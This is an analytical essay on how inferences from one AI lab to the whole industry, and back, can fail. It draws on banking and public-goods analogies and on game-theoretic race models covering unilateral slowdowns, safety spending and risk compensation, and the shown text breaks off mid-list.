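# Fallacies of composition in AI safety: from one developer to the whole industry

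## When a claim about one developer does not carry over to all of them

The fallacy of composition is inferring, without justification, that what is true of each part is true of the whole. The fallacy of division is the same error in reverse, from the whole to each of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* illustrates both with an investigative team. Every member may be an excellent researcher, yet the team may be a bad one because the members cannot work together. An excellent team may also include people who are not excellent researchers, such as those who run the office.

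Both errors matter in AI safety because people often reason from single companies to the industry and back, and only some of these inferences are sound. When one company slows down, spends more on safety, or passes an audit, an observer may conclude that the world is safer by about that much. Another observer may judge the industry dangerous and conclude that each company in it must be dangerous too.

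The companies in question are mostly frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by what models can do and sets no threshold for their size or training compute, so a lab can drop out of the group if its models stop improving. Many of these companies have a safety framework, a published policy that links the capability levels of the company's own models to the safeguards it will apply. Companies began to publish such policies in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and sixteen companies promised one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework during 2025.

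Marginal risk is the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline, such as a rival's model already on the market. The measure is useful, but it can hide risk that builds up across releases. If ten releases each add half a percentage point of risk over the one before, total risk rises by five points, though no single assessment shows more than half a point. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question how to describe risk so that results stay comparable and still capture what accumulates across the ecosystem.

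Some labs also release models with open weights, which means they publish the numbers that training produces so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. People often call these models open source, though the release usually leaves out the training data and code. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are public. One lab's decision to release a model therefore has a lasting effect on all the others.

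### When the step from part to whole is valid

Many inferences from parts to wholes are valid. If every part of a chair is wooden, the chair is wooden, but a chair made entirely of cheap parts may still be expensive. In *The fallacies of composition and division*, the argumentation theorists van Eemeren and Grootendorst proposed two tests for distinguishing these cases. The property must be absolute, meaning we can tell whether a thing has it without comparing the thing to a standard. It must also be independent of structure, meaning the arrangement of the parts makes no difference.

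On this account, a property transfers from parts to whole, or from whole to parts, only if it passes both tests. "Wooden" and "white" pass both. "Light" fails the first because the standard for a light bolt is not the standard for a light tractor, so a machine built entirely of light parts can be heavy. "Poisonous" fails the second, since sodium and chlorine are both poisonous but together make table salt. "World-class", said of a football team, fails both. A cabinet can be irresolute even if every minister is resolute, if the ministers want different things.

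"Safe", applied to an AI developer, seems to be both relative and structure-dependent. It is relative because it depends on how much risk the speaker will tolerate, and a level that seems tolerable in one company may not be tolerable in an industry of twenty. It is structure-dependent because it also depends on how companies, users and systems affect one another. So the form of the argument "every lab is safe, therefore the industry is safe" does not by itself support the conclusion.

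Finocchiaro (2014), in *Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality*, points out that the two tests give at best necessary conditions for a valid transfer, and that arguments from parts to whole often have some inductive strength even when they are deductively invalid. If every lab is careful, for example, that is some evidence about the industry. Finocchiaro also separates three kinds of inference that writers call the fallacy of composition. The first goes from each to all taken together. A bus burns more fuel than a car, but it does not follow that all buses together burn more than all cars together. The second goes from the parts of an object to the whole, as from the bolts to the machine. The third goes from the members of a group to the group, as when a farmer who gains by grazing cattle on common land infers that all the farmers would gain if they all did it. Most arguments about AI developers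 are of the third kind, but the first arises whenever someone compares one reckless lab with many fairly careful ones.

Logicians disagree about how often people commit the fallacy of composition. Richard Whately thought in 1826 that no fallacy was more common, while Howard Kahane wrote in his 1973 textbook that non-trivial examples from real life were unusual. Finocchiaro suggests studying cases where one person accuses another of the fallacy, because the accusation is also an argument and can be wrong. Anyone who generalizes from one lab to all labs should therefore explain why the property carries over, and a critic who calls this a fallacy should identify a mechanism that stops it from doing so.

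### Thrift and banking

The best-known mechanism is the paradox of thrift, from economics. A household can save more by spending less, but Keynes, in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), denied that a country saves more when every household does the same. One person's spending is another person's income. A single saver's cut is too small to affect her own income, but when everybody cuts at once, incomes fall and people cannot save as much as they had planned.

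Vermann (2012), in *Wait, Is Saving Good or Bad?*, an explainer from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives the example of someone who saves $100 a month by no longer eating out. Restaurant staff lose hours and tips, and then spend less themselves. Vermann explains that the paradox of thrift remains controversial because in the long run businesses borrow what people have saved and buy machinery with it, which raises output. The inference from one saver to all savers may therefore fail in a recession but hold over a longer period. The inference depends on the premise that total income stays the same while people save, which the saver has no reason to notice.

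Banking is closer to AI safety because the property at stake is also safety. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues (2009) argued in *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* that regulators had assumed they could make the system safe by making each bank safe. They explicitly called this a fallacy of composition. When an asset becomes riskier, a prudent bank sells it. If many banks sell the same asset, its price collapses, the banks that still hold it look weaker, and they have to sell more. Banks that each act as a careful supervisor would want can therefore together cause the fall in prices they were trying to escape.

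They proposed keeping the bank-by-bank rules, which they considered valid and necessary but insufficient alone. They wanted regulators to add a second set of rules for the system as a whole, chiefly by making banks hold more capital (their own funds, which can absorb losses) when credit grows unusually fast and letting them draw it down after the boom. They were also careful not to overextend the argument. When a car company fails, its competitors tend to benefit because they pick up its customers, whereas a bank's failure tends to hurt other banks that have lent to it, traded with it, or merely resemble it. Anyone drawing an analogy from banking to AI therefore has to show that AI developers relate to one another more as banks do than as car makers do.

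### Four reasons why a total differs from its parts

Individual contributions can combine in different ways. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three rules in 1983, and Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies them to the reliability of systems that several people maintain, using the defence of a city as an illustration. If the strength of a single wall depends on the builders' combined labour, the rule is the sum of their efforts. If the enemy will come over the wall at its lowest point, the least effort decides, and the rule is weakest link. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, the greatest effort decides, and the rule is best shot. Depending on the rule, the same improvement by one builder can add to the city's defence, make no difference to it, or determine it entirely.

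Mixed cases are common. Hirshleifer (1985), in the correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gives a formula for those that lie between a sum and a weakest link:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here X is the amount of the good that everyone enjoys, the x's are individual contributions ranked from smallest to largest, and the w's are weights. If every weight is one, X is the sum of the contributions. If the first weight is one and the others are zero, only the smallest contribution counts. If the weights decline from first to last, the least careful member matters most but the others still matter, which is probably more realistic for a group of companies.

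The second reason is that others respond, and Varian's model shows that their response depends on the rule of combination. Each party i receives

P(F(x₁, x₂))·vᵢ − cᵢ·xᵢ

where xᵢ is its effort, cᵢ the cost of each unit of effort, vᵢ the value it places on a working system, and P the probability that the system works. F stands for the combined effort: x₁ + x₂ for a sum, min(x₁, x₂) for a weakest link, max(x₁, x₂) for a best shot. Write x̄₁ for the amount party 1 would supply if it had to do everything alone. Under a sum, party 1 supplies x̄₁ − x₂, or nothing once x₂ is larger than x̄₁. Every unit that party 2 adds leads party 1 to withdraw one, until the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the other rides free. Under a weakest link, party 1 supplies min(x₂, x̄₁). It matches party 2 up to its own limit, and the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost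 sets the level for both.

One party's extra effort can thus lead the other to do less, or more, even if neither party's goals change. Varian's parties at least share an interest in the system working. Rival companies also compete for customers and investors, which gives them more reasons to react to each other and makes it harder to predict whether they will do more or less.

Several systems can also fail together because they share something, such as data, a method or a test. This is called a correlated failure. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) starts from a single safety technique that fails with probability 0.01. Adding a second technique with the same failure rate lowers the probability that both fail to 0.0001 if the two are independent. If whatever defeats the first also defeats the second, the probability stays at 0.01. Brunnermeier and colleagues observed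 something similar in bank failures. When the Icelandic bank Glitnir collapsed, Landsbanki and Kaupthing soon followed because lenders saw the three as alike. A bank that collapses because of its own fraud, as Barings did, puts other banks at much less risk.

Finally, parts can interact to produce something that none of them has alone. The result can be benign, as with table salt, but harmless components can also combine into a harmful whole. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents, neither able to reach a forbidden capability alone, can reach it by combining their capabilities. Inspecting each agent more carefully would not reveal the problem, since neither is faulty on its own.

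### Six labs

A small calculation shows how much these distinctions matter. Industry risk is the probability of a given severe harm from all developers' systems combined. Suppose six frontier labs each have a 2% chance per year (an invented figure) of causing such a harm, and one failure anywhere is enough. Suppose also that each lab's chance stays fixed, so no lab reacts to another and no two systems interact.

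If six labs each have a 2% chance of causing a given harm in a year, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes it that year is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11.4%. At that rate, each lab has about a 55% chance of going thirty years without causing the harm, but the chance that all six avoid it for even six years is only about 48%.

If failures always coincide, perhaps because all six labs rely on the same flawed test, industry risk is only 2%. But the expected number of failures per year is still 0.12, the same as when failures are independent, because all six labs fail together. For a harm that happens only if all six labs fail in the same year, the probability rises from less than one in ten billion when failures are independent to 2% when they coincide. If a shared cause accounts for half of each lab's risk, industry risk is a little under 7%.

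The example also shows why the fallacy of division, inferring one lab's risk from the industry's, is an error. An outsider who knew only that industry risk was 11.4% could not tell whether six labs each carried a 2% risk or one lab carried all of it and the other five carried none.

In the next example, one of the six labs has a 20% risk of failure. In the right-hand column below, "always coincide" means that the safer labs fail only in years when the riskiest lab also fails.

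| Yearly risk at each lab | Industry risk if failures are independent | Industry risk if failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Six labs at 2% | 11.4% | 2% |
| Five at 2%, one at 20% | 27.7% | 20% |
| Five at 1%, one at 20% | 23.9% | 20% |
| Five at 2%, one at 10% | 18.6% | 10% |

Suppose five labs each have a 2% risk of failure, a sixth has a 20% risk, and failures are independent. If the five safer labs all halve their risk, the total falls by 3.8 percentage points. If the worst lab halves its own, the total falls by 9.0. This is only partly a weakest-link effect, because a one-point reduction counts for nearly as much at one lab as at another. It lowers the total by 0.90 of a point at the 20% lab and by 0.74 at a 2% lab. The worst lab matters more mainly because halving its risk removes ten points, while halving the risk at the other five removes five points combined. The worst lab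 alone determines the total only when failures always coincide. In that case, the industry's risk would stay at 20% even if the other five labs cut theirs to zero.

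## One lab slows down while its rivals do not

People who think AI is advancing too fast often reason that slower development would lower the risk, so a lab that slows down lowers it in proportion. By this reasoning, if one of three similar labs in a race slows to a safe pace, the world gets about a third of the benefit of all three slowing. But the premise is about a common rule, which limits every relevant developer at once, while the conclusion is about unilateral restraint, a limit that one developer sets on itself whatever its rivals do. Since the argument moves from the whole industry to one of its parts, it may be a case of the fallacy of division.

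At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) interpret these answers as a sign that the firms would welcome slowing down together but not alone.

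### Three labs, one hazard and a prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a model to quantify the effect of one lab's restraint. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when an AI system can automate machine learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs go through this period at the same time. Each divides its computing power, or compute, among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research always gets 5%. Each lab chooses only the share x that goes to capability research and keeps it fixed throughout.

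A lab that puts half its compute into capability research gets through the period in 18 months. Halving that share to 25% delays it by only about four months, for two reasons. Research has diminishing returns, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. Each lab's compute also doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more of it by the time it reaches the later stages.

The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. For a single lab it is

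λ = [h(F) + k(F)·Ḟ]·e^(−S)

where F is the capability of the lab's best model and Ḟ is the speed at which F rises. The first term is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, and the second is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. S is accumulated safety knowledge, which shrinks both. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would have been.

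Slowing down therefore has two opposite effects on risk. The lab knows more about safety when it reaches each capability level, but it also spends longer at that level. Gan finds that if safety research produced no new knowledge, delay would only add exposure to risk, and neither a racing lab nor a common rule would slow development. So the inference's premise that slower development lowers risk already depends on labs using the extra time to learn.

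The cumulative hazard H is the hazard added up over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is about 1.39, which gives a probability of 75%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as a scenario rather than as estimates.

Each of the N labs contributes one Nth of the industry's cumulative hazard, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a business worth B and one lab also wins a prize Π, which stands for commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning. Each month of head start multiplies them by e^κ, where κ measures how much the market rewards speed. At the value Gan uses, 0.075, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins with probability 55% instead of one third. The lab's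 expected payoff is

U = e^(−industry hazard) · e^(−rT) · (Π·p + B)

where T is its arrival date, p its chance of winning the prize, and r the rate at which it discounts the future, 0.25% a month.

### What a month of delay is worth

Let V be the reduction in cumulative hazard when every lab delays by one more month. Suppose three evenly matched labs are racing and one considers delaying by an extra month alone.

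Only its own third of the hazard changes, so the delay removes V/3. Against this the lab loses 0.25% of its payoff to discounting. Its chance of winning the prize also drops by about 1.7 percentage points. Gan sets the prize at three times B, which makes that drop worth another 2.5% of what the lab expects to receive. The lab accepts the delay if V/3 is at least 2.75%, that is, if V is at least 8.25% a month. For any number of labs, the condition is

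V/N ≥ r + κ(N−1)π/N, or V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + NB), here one half.

Under a common rule, all the labs take the extra month together. All of V counts, and no lab falls behind, so no lab's odds of winning change. The only downside of waiting is discounting, so waiting is worthwhile when V ≥ r. With Gan's numbers, a racing lab needs a hazard reduction of 8.3% a month before it will wait, while under a common rule 0.25% is enough, about one thirty-third as much.

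These thresholds differ partly because of the hazard externality, the added danger that one lab's speed imposes on others and that the lab does not count. Including it changes r to Nr and raises the threshold from 0.25% to 0.75%. The contest for the prize adds the remaining 7.5 percentage points.

Gan chose κ so that racing labs would put exactly half their compute into capability research, rather than measuring how strongly the market rewards speed. The 8.3% therefore indicates how strong competition would have to be to make labs race that fast despite that much danger, but it is not evidence that real labs are under this much pressure.

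### What one lab achieves

| Case | Share of compute in capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab adopts the common rule's pace alone | 0.06%; rivals 35% | 69 months; rivals about 20 | 57% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
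| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule nearly halts capability research. Labs still reach the end of the period because compute doubles more than eleven times in 69 months, so 0.06% of a lab's compute at the end is more than its entire stock at the start.

When one lab adopts this pace alone, its rivals cut their research from 50% to 35% of compute and risk falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction achieved when every lab follows the rule. Milder restraint by one lab achieves a similar share. If one lab cuts its research to 10% of compute, risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if every lab observes the same limit, so the lab acting alone achieves 30% of the reduction.

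A proportional share would have been 33%, and the inference looks only slightly too optimistic because two errors partly cancel out. If the rivals had not reacted, cumulative hazard would have fallen by exactly a third of the common rule's reduction, as the inference predicts, but the probability of catastrophe would have fallen only to about 61%, a fifth of the common rule's gain. With two dangerous labs still running, one of them would cause a catastrophe anyway in many of the cases where the third lab would have caused one. The rivals' own slowdown then reduces the risk from 61% to 57%. Competitors' reactions therefore help the restrained lab in this scenario, and it falls short of a third of the gain because a high risk from several sources is hard to reduce by removing one of them.

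The restrained lab arrives about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to roughly one in a hundred. By Gan's formula, its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even after counting the lower risk of catastrophe. If all three labs slowed to its pace, each one's expected payoff would more than triple. A lab's leaders can therefore sincerely want a common rule and still have good reason not to slow down first.

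A voluntary pledge by all three labs would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. At the common rule's pace, another month of delay removes only 0.25% of the hazard, far less than a racing lab would require to accept that delay. A modest rule that binds all three labs lowers the risk more than a near-halt by one. Even if the rule can add no more than a year, it brings the risk down to 47%, ten percentage points lower than the near-halt does.

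How much of the danger is due to the prize for speed depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize first cuts risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the level under the common rule. If each lab instead starts by counting all the hazard that its own research adds, risk falls to 33%, and removing the prize after that accounts for only 39% of the total gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates in effect gives every advantage of speed, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to that danger.

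### When rivals speed up instead

Rivals do not always slow down when one lab does. Each of them becomes more likely to win, which affects its incentives in two ways. The contest is now closer to a race between two labs, where a little extra speed improves a lab's odds by more, and this encourages it to speed up. But each remaining lab also expects to gain more, so the same improvement in its odds is smaller relative to what it would lose in a catastrophe, and this encourages caution.

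For a small step back from a level race, Gan shows that the second effect wins and rivals slow down if

Π/B > N(N−2)

and that they speed up if Π/B is smaller. With two labs the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows. With three, the prize has to be worth more than three times the business that each lab keeps anyway, and with six labs more than 24 times. The condition is equivalent to saying that the prize must make up more than (N−2)/(N−1) of the industry's total value, which is half with three labs and four fifths with six. In a crowded field where losing is survivable, a lab that eases off slightly may thus prompt the others to press harder.

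Gan's three-lab scenario lies exactly on the boundary, so rivals don't react to a small step back. They do slow down after a large one, as the fall from 50% to 35% shows.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about restraint. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises the chance of being first to artificial general intelligence, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three work, they conclude that if one company can credibly commit to more caution, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them may end up better off. Gan's condition suggests that his disagreement with them may come from how much a lab still has if it loses. It does not come from whether rivals believe the promise, since Gan also lets the restrained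 lab commit itself.

### A lower hazard, and the limits of the model

The baseline 75% chance of catastrophe is at the high end of forecasters' estimates, and Gan repeats the main calculations at 25%. A racing lab then accepts a month of delay if it reduces the hazard by at least 1.7%, which is about seven times the common rule's threshold, compared with 33 times in the baseline. The common rule would lower the risk from 25% to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the baseline. The prize matters less at the lower risk. Removing it first closes 69% of the gap, and its contribution averaged over both orders of removal falls from 65% to 44%, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

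Gan calculates the effect of one lab's restraint only for a total risk of 75%. If the total risk is 25%, a lab that adopted the common rule's pace while its rivals kept to their old pace would lower the risk to about 18.5%. That is 31% of the reduction that would follow if every lab adopted the rule. The proportional inference is nearly right about the direct effect when the total risk is low, because one lab's danger seldom duplicates another's. The inference becomes less accurate as the total risk rises, and the people most tempted to rely on it tend to think the risk is high.

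Several of the model's simplifications affect these figures. Labs choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot slow down in response to a rival. Safety effort is fixed at 5%, although Gan also finds that if every lab spends more on safety, labs use part of the improvement to race harder. The labs' payoffs exclude revenue from customers during the takeoff period. The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the risk at full speed is below about 12%, because no value of κ then makes labs settle at 50% research. Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and the 27% in particular is no more than that. The finding that one lab gets well under half of the common gain seems more secure, since it follows mostly from the arithmetic of three similar sources of danger.

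### When the most advanced lab sets the danger

Gan adds up the labs' hazards, the rule Hirshleifer called a sum. If the least careful or most advanced lab alone determines the risk, one lab's restraint can achieve much less, or nothing.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models an extreme case, in which the risk depends only on the least restricted version of a technology. Each player chooses how many restrictions to place on its own version. Fewer restrictions make that version more powerful in the competition, but if any version's restrictions fall below some unknown level, the result is a catastrophe for everyone. A player who is more careful than the most reckless rival therefore gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. As a result, a race in which everyone is as reckless as possible is always an equilibrium, meaning that no player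 can gain by changing course alone.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also ties the danger to the leading lab, but its model lets firms watch each other and change speed at any time. Each of two firms chooses a development speed from zero to one, while safety research advances at a constant rate g between those limits. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability stays at or below the level safety research can handle. Above that level a disaster can happen, and the hazard stays the same or grows as the firm gets further ahead of safety research. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at a lower rate β with its rival's.

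In this setting, a slowdown by the firm that is behind does not directly affect the danger. A slowdown by the leader reduces the danger, but only until the rival catches up. What happens then depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh summarize this as an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would leave the value to the firms of a race starting from the safety threshold unchanged.

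- If the effective hazard is below (1−g)(α−β), racing sustains itself and pacing does not. Two level firms cannot keep to the speed of safety research indefinitely, because either would do better by racing whatever the other did.
- Between (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α, both racing and pacing sustain themselves, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above (1−g)α, pacing still sustains itself, but constant racing does not. Racing is now so dangerous that a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never will.

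The middle range, where the effective hazard lies between the two boundaries, is the most interesting for a lab considering slowing down first. In one of the paper's examples, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.0 and the effective hazard is 0.9. A firm with a small lead slows to the speed of safety research and lets its rival draw level. If the rival then slows to the same speed, both are permanently safe. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has gained a short safe interval but lost its lead. It ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would have had by racing from the start. By the paper's formulas, two level firms that both keep to the speed of safety research get 0.40 each.

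The same slowdown by the same lab can therefore achieve as much as a common rule would, or almost nothing. Gan's model excludes the first outcome because its labs set their pace once and cannot change it later. His 27% figure applies to restraint that rivals treat as a fixed market condition, not to restraint that invites them to slow down in return.

An offer works only if the other side sees it. Fudenberg and Koh add a version in which a new model stays hidden inside the company for a fixed time before release. A firm that breaks the common pace can then race unnoticed and build a lead that its rival never closes. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough, so firms may gain by letting outside evaluators track their unreleased models.

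Slow news does more harm in *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent and the danger ends only once both firms have stopped. If each firm learns very late that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster because each expects the other to keep going. If news travels fast enough, and a technical condition on payoffs holds, both firms always stop eventually. But Fudenberg and Koh point out that quick detection also tempts each firm to stop second, since it loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped.

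### More competitors

If one lab's restraint achieves so little, it matters whether the problem grows as more labs join. The models give different answers because they hold different things fixed. The table sets Gan's results beside figures from Polborn's formula, for an example in which the benefit of winning is a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe and a small advantage greatly raises the chance of winning. Only the directions of change are comparable between the two, not the levels.

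| Number of labs | Hazard cut a lab demands per month of delay (Gan) | Share of compute in capability research (Gan) | Risk (Gan) | Risk in the safest equilibrium (Polborn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% | 42% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% | 39% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% | 35% |

In Gan's version, each additional lab dilutes responsibility. Total hazard at a given pace stays the same, so when a fourth lab joins, each lab considers only a quarter of the danger it creates, rather than a third. Each also has one more rival to take the prize from. In Polborn's version, whoever pushes the limit faces the whole catastrophe however many others share it, and in a larger field a small increase in recklessness is less likely to decide who wins. Two rivals are therefore the worst case, provided that the keenest player values the prize no more than avoiding the catastrophe.

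Gan also tries a version in which each added lab brings its own fixed amount of hazard. This assumption seems more natural for AI, since a new frontier lab does not make the existing ones safer. The threshold for accepting delay then peaks at three labs and falls, so individual labs may slow down as the field grows beyond that. Total risk still rises in every case he calculates, from one lab to five, because there are more sources of danger.

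Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's total resources fixed and find that splitting them among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, which raises the risk. They also find that above a critical market size, a firm's expected value from reaching artificial general intelligence turns from positive to negative, yet firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in the UChicago Harris account that a firm that leaves the race is still exposed to whatever the others build, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

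## Spending more on safety, at one lab and at every lab

A lab that will not slow down alone may still spend more on safety. Whether this makes the industry safer depends on how rivals respond, and on whether a lab that loses the race can still affect the outcome. Some people conclude that the spending makes the industry safer by as much as it makes the lab's own models safer. Others conclude that it is wasted, because safety work makes the lab lose its lead to less careful rivals.

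### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

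A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, ability matters more to winning than cutting corners does.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e. But if it wins, which happens one time in n, the risk of disaster is higher by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

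s·e/µ = 1/n, or s = µ/(en)

Each team chooses s = µ/(en), or s = 1 if µ/(en) is greater than 1. When s is below 1, the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which grows with the number of teams, n. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it gives less weight to the disaster its own AI might cause, but cutting a corner still improves its odds of winning by as much as before.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so the weakest teams take the most risk. As long as µ is below en − e + 1, the risk of disaster is

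1 − nµ/((n+1)(en − e + 1))

If every team knows every capability, the winner's safety depends on its lead Δ over the second team. It chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, because at that level the second team no longer gains by cutting its own safety to get ahead. The risk is then

1 − µ/(e(n+1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n+1)µⁿ)

where the last term applies only if µ is larger than e.

If two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 know nothing, each chooses s = 0.5 and the risk is 50%. If they know everything, the average lead is one third, so the winner's average safety is also one third and the risk is 67%. The formulas give the following risks at µ = 1.

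| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Information raises the danger because a team that knows it is weak, or sees a rival close behind, cuts its precautions further than a team that knows nothing. But at lower enmity, full information can be safer than private information, as the table shows. More teams can also lower the risk if ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. At µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because a weak team seldom wins against four others. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) uses a related model of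 races between states and finds public information less dangerous than private information unless a small lead nearly decides the race.

Lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous, and teams can lower it by agreeing to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to give part of the prize away. If every team pledges half to causes it values as highly as its own profits, enmity is effectively halved. For two fully informed teams that start at e = 1, this reduces the risk from 67% to 42%.

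### One team takes more care

The same model can test both conclusions about safety spending. Suppose two teams know nothing about capabilities, µ and e are both 1, and one team raises its safety from 0.5 to 0.75. If its rival stays at 0.5, the safer team wins only 28% of the time, and the risk falls from 50% to 43%. If both teams move to 0.75, the risk falls to 25%. One team acting alone therefore achieves 28% of the reduction that both would achieve together, though it is half of the industry.

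If one team takes every precaution, the risk falls slightly less, only to 44%, because that team wins just one race in eight. The complaint that safety work is wasted comes closest to being true in this case.

But if the rival sees and believes the careful team's commitment, its best choice is to raise its own safety to about 0.65, because it can take more precautions against a slower opponent. The risk then falls to 31%. The careful team wins 41% of the time instead of 50%, but its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.31 because a win is now much more likely to end well. The commitment has to be binding, because once the rival has moved to 0.65, the careful team would gain by cutting its own safety to about 0.59.

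### When safer technology invites more risk

Precautions in this model slow a team down. A new safety method that made everyone's AI safer without slowing anyone down might still not reduce the risk. Suppose the method adds 0.1 to each team's probability of success in the two-team example. Each team then cuts its own precautions by 0.1, and the risk stays at 50%, because the balance of gain and loss fixes the total probability of success, whatever its source. The risk falls only if the method adds more than 0.5, since the teams then have no precautions left to cut.

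This is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each risky step less dangerous. It does not require a race. In a model with a single lab, Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, lets outsiders do an amount S of safety work, after which the lab chooses how capable a system to deploy, C. Humanity survives with probability e^(−C/S), and the lab's expected payoff is

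e^(−C/S) · (C + k)

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and k is how much better the lab considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The lab does best by choosing C = S − k, or zero if S is smaller than k.

If k is zero, the probability of survival is about 37% however much safety work anyone does. If k is positive, which Trammell considers more typical, a lab deploys nothing when the technology is very unsafe, so the risk is zero. As safety improves, the lab begins to deploy, and the risk rises. Safety work reduces the risk only if k is negative, meaning that the lab considers life without AI worse than the catastrophe.

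These results change if a lab's gain from pushing further is limited. The table uses k = 1, and its last column adds a limit of C = 3.

| Safety work S | Capability chosen with no limit | Risk with no limit | Risk with a limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 53% |
| 8 | 7 | 58% | 31% |
| 40 | 39 | 62% | 7% |

With a limit, safety work first raises the risk and later lowers it. Trammell compares this with aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be fewer crashes. Once flying was common, further safety improvements reduced accidents because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

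The effect of better safety technology depends on how much labs are holding back. One commenter on the notes objected that AI labs show no meaningful restraint today and may never show any, in which case they have nothing to compensate for and safety work is simply good. Trammell agreed that concern about safety constrains labs little now, but thought this could well change once systems offer enormous benefits alongside large risks. Trammell also expects compensation to be only partial in most fields, and delayed. The notes contain no claim about its size in AI.

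Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft they describe as preliminary, reach a similar result for two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology. Each state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn. A disaster harms both. In an example with enmity of 0.3, where 1 would make losing as bad as a disaster, each state's behaviour depends on the chance that one use of its most powerful version causes a disaster:

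- Below about 17%, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can hold back.
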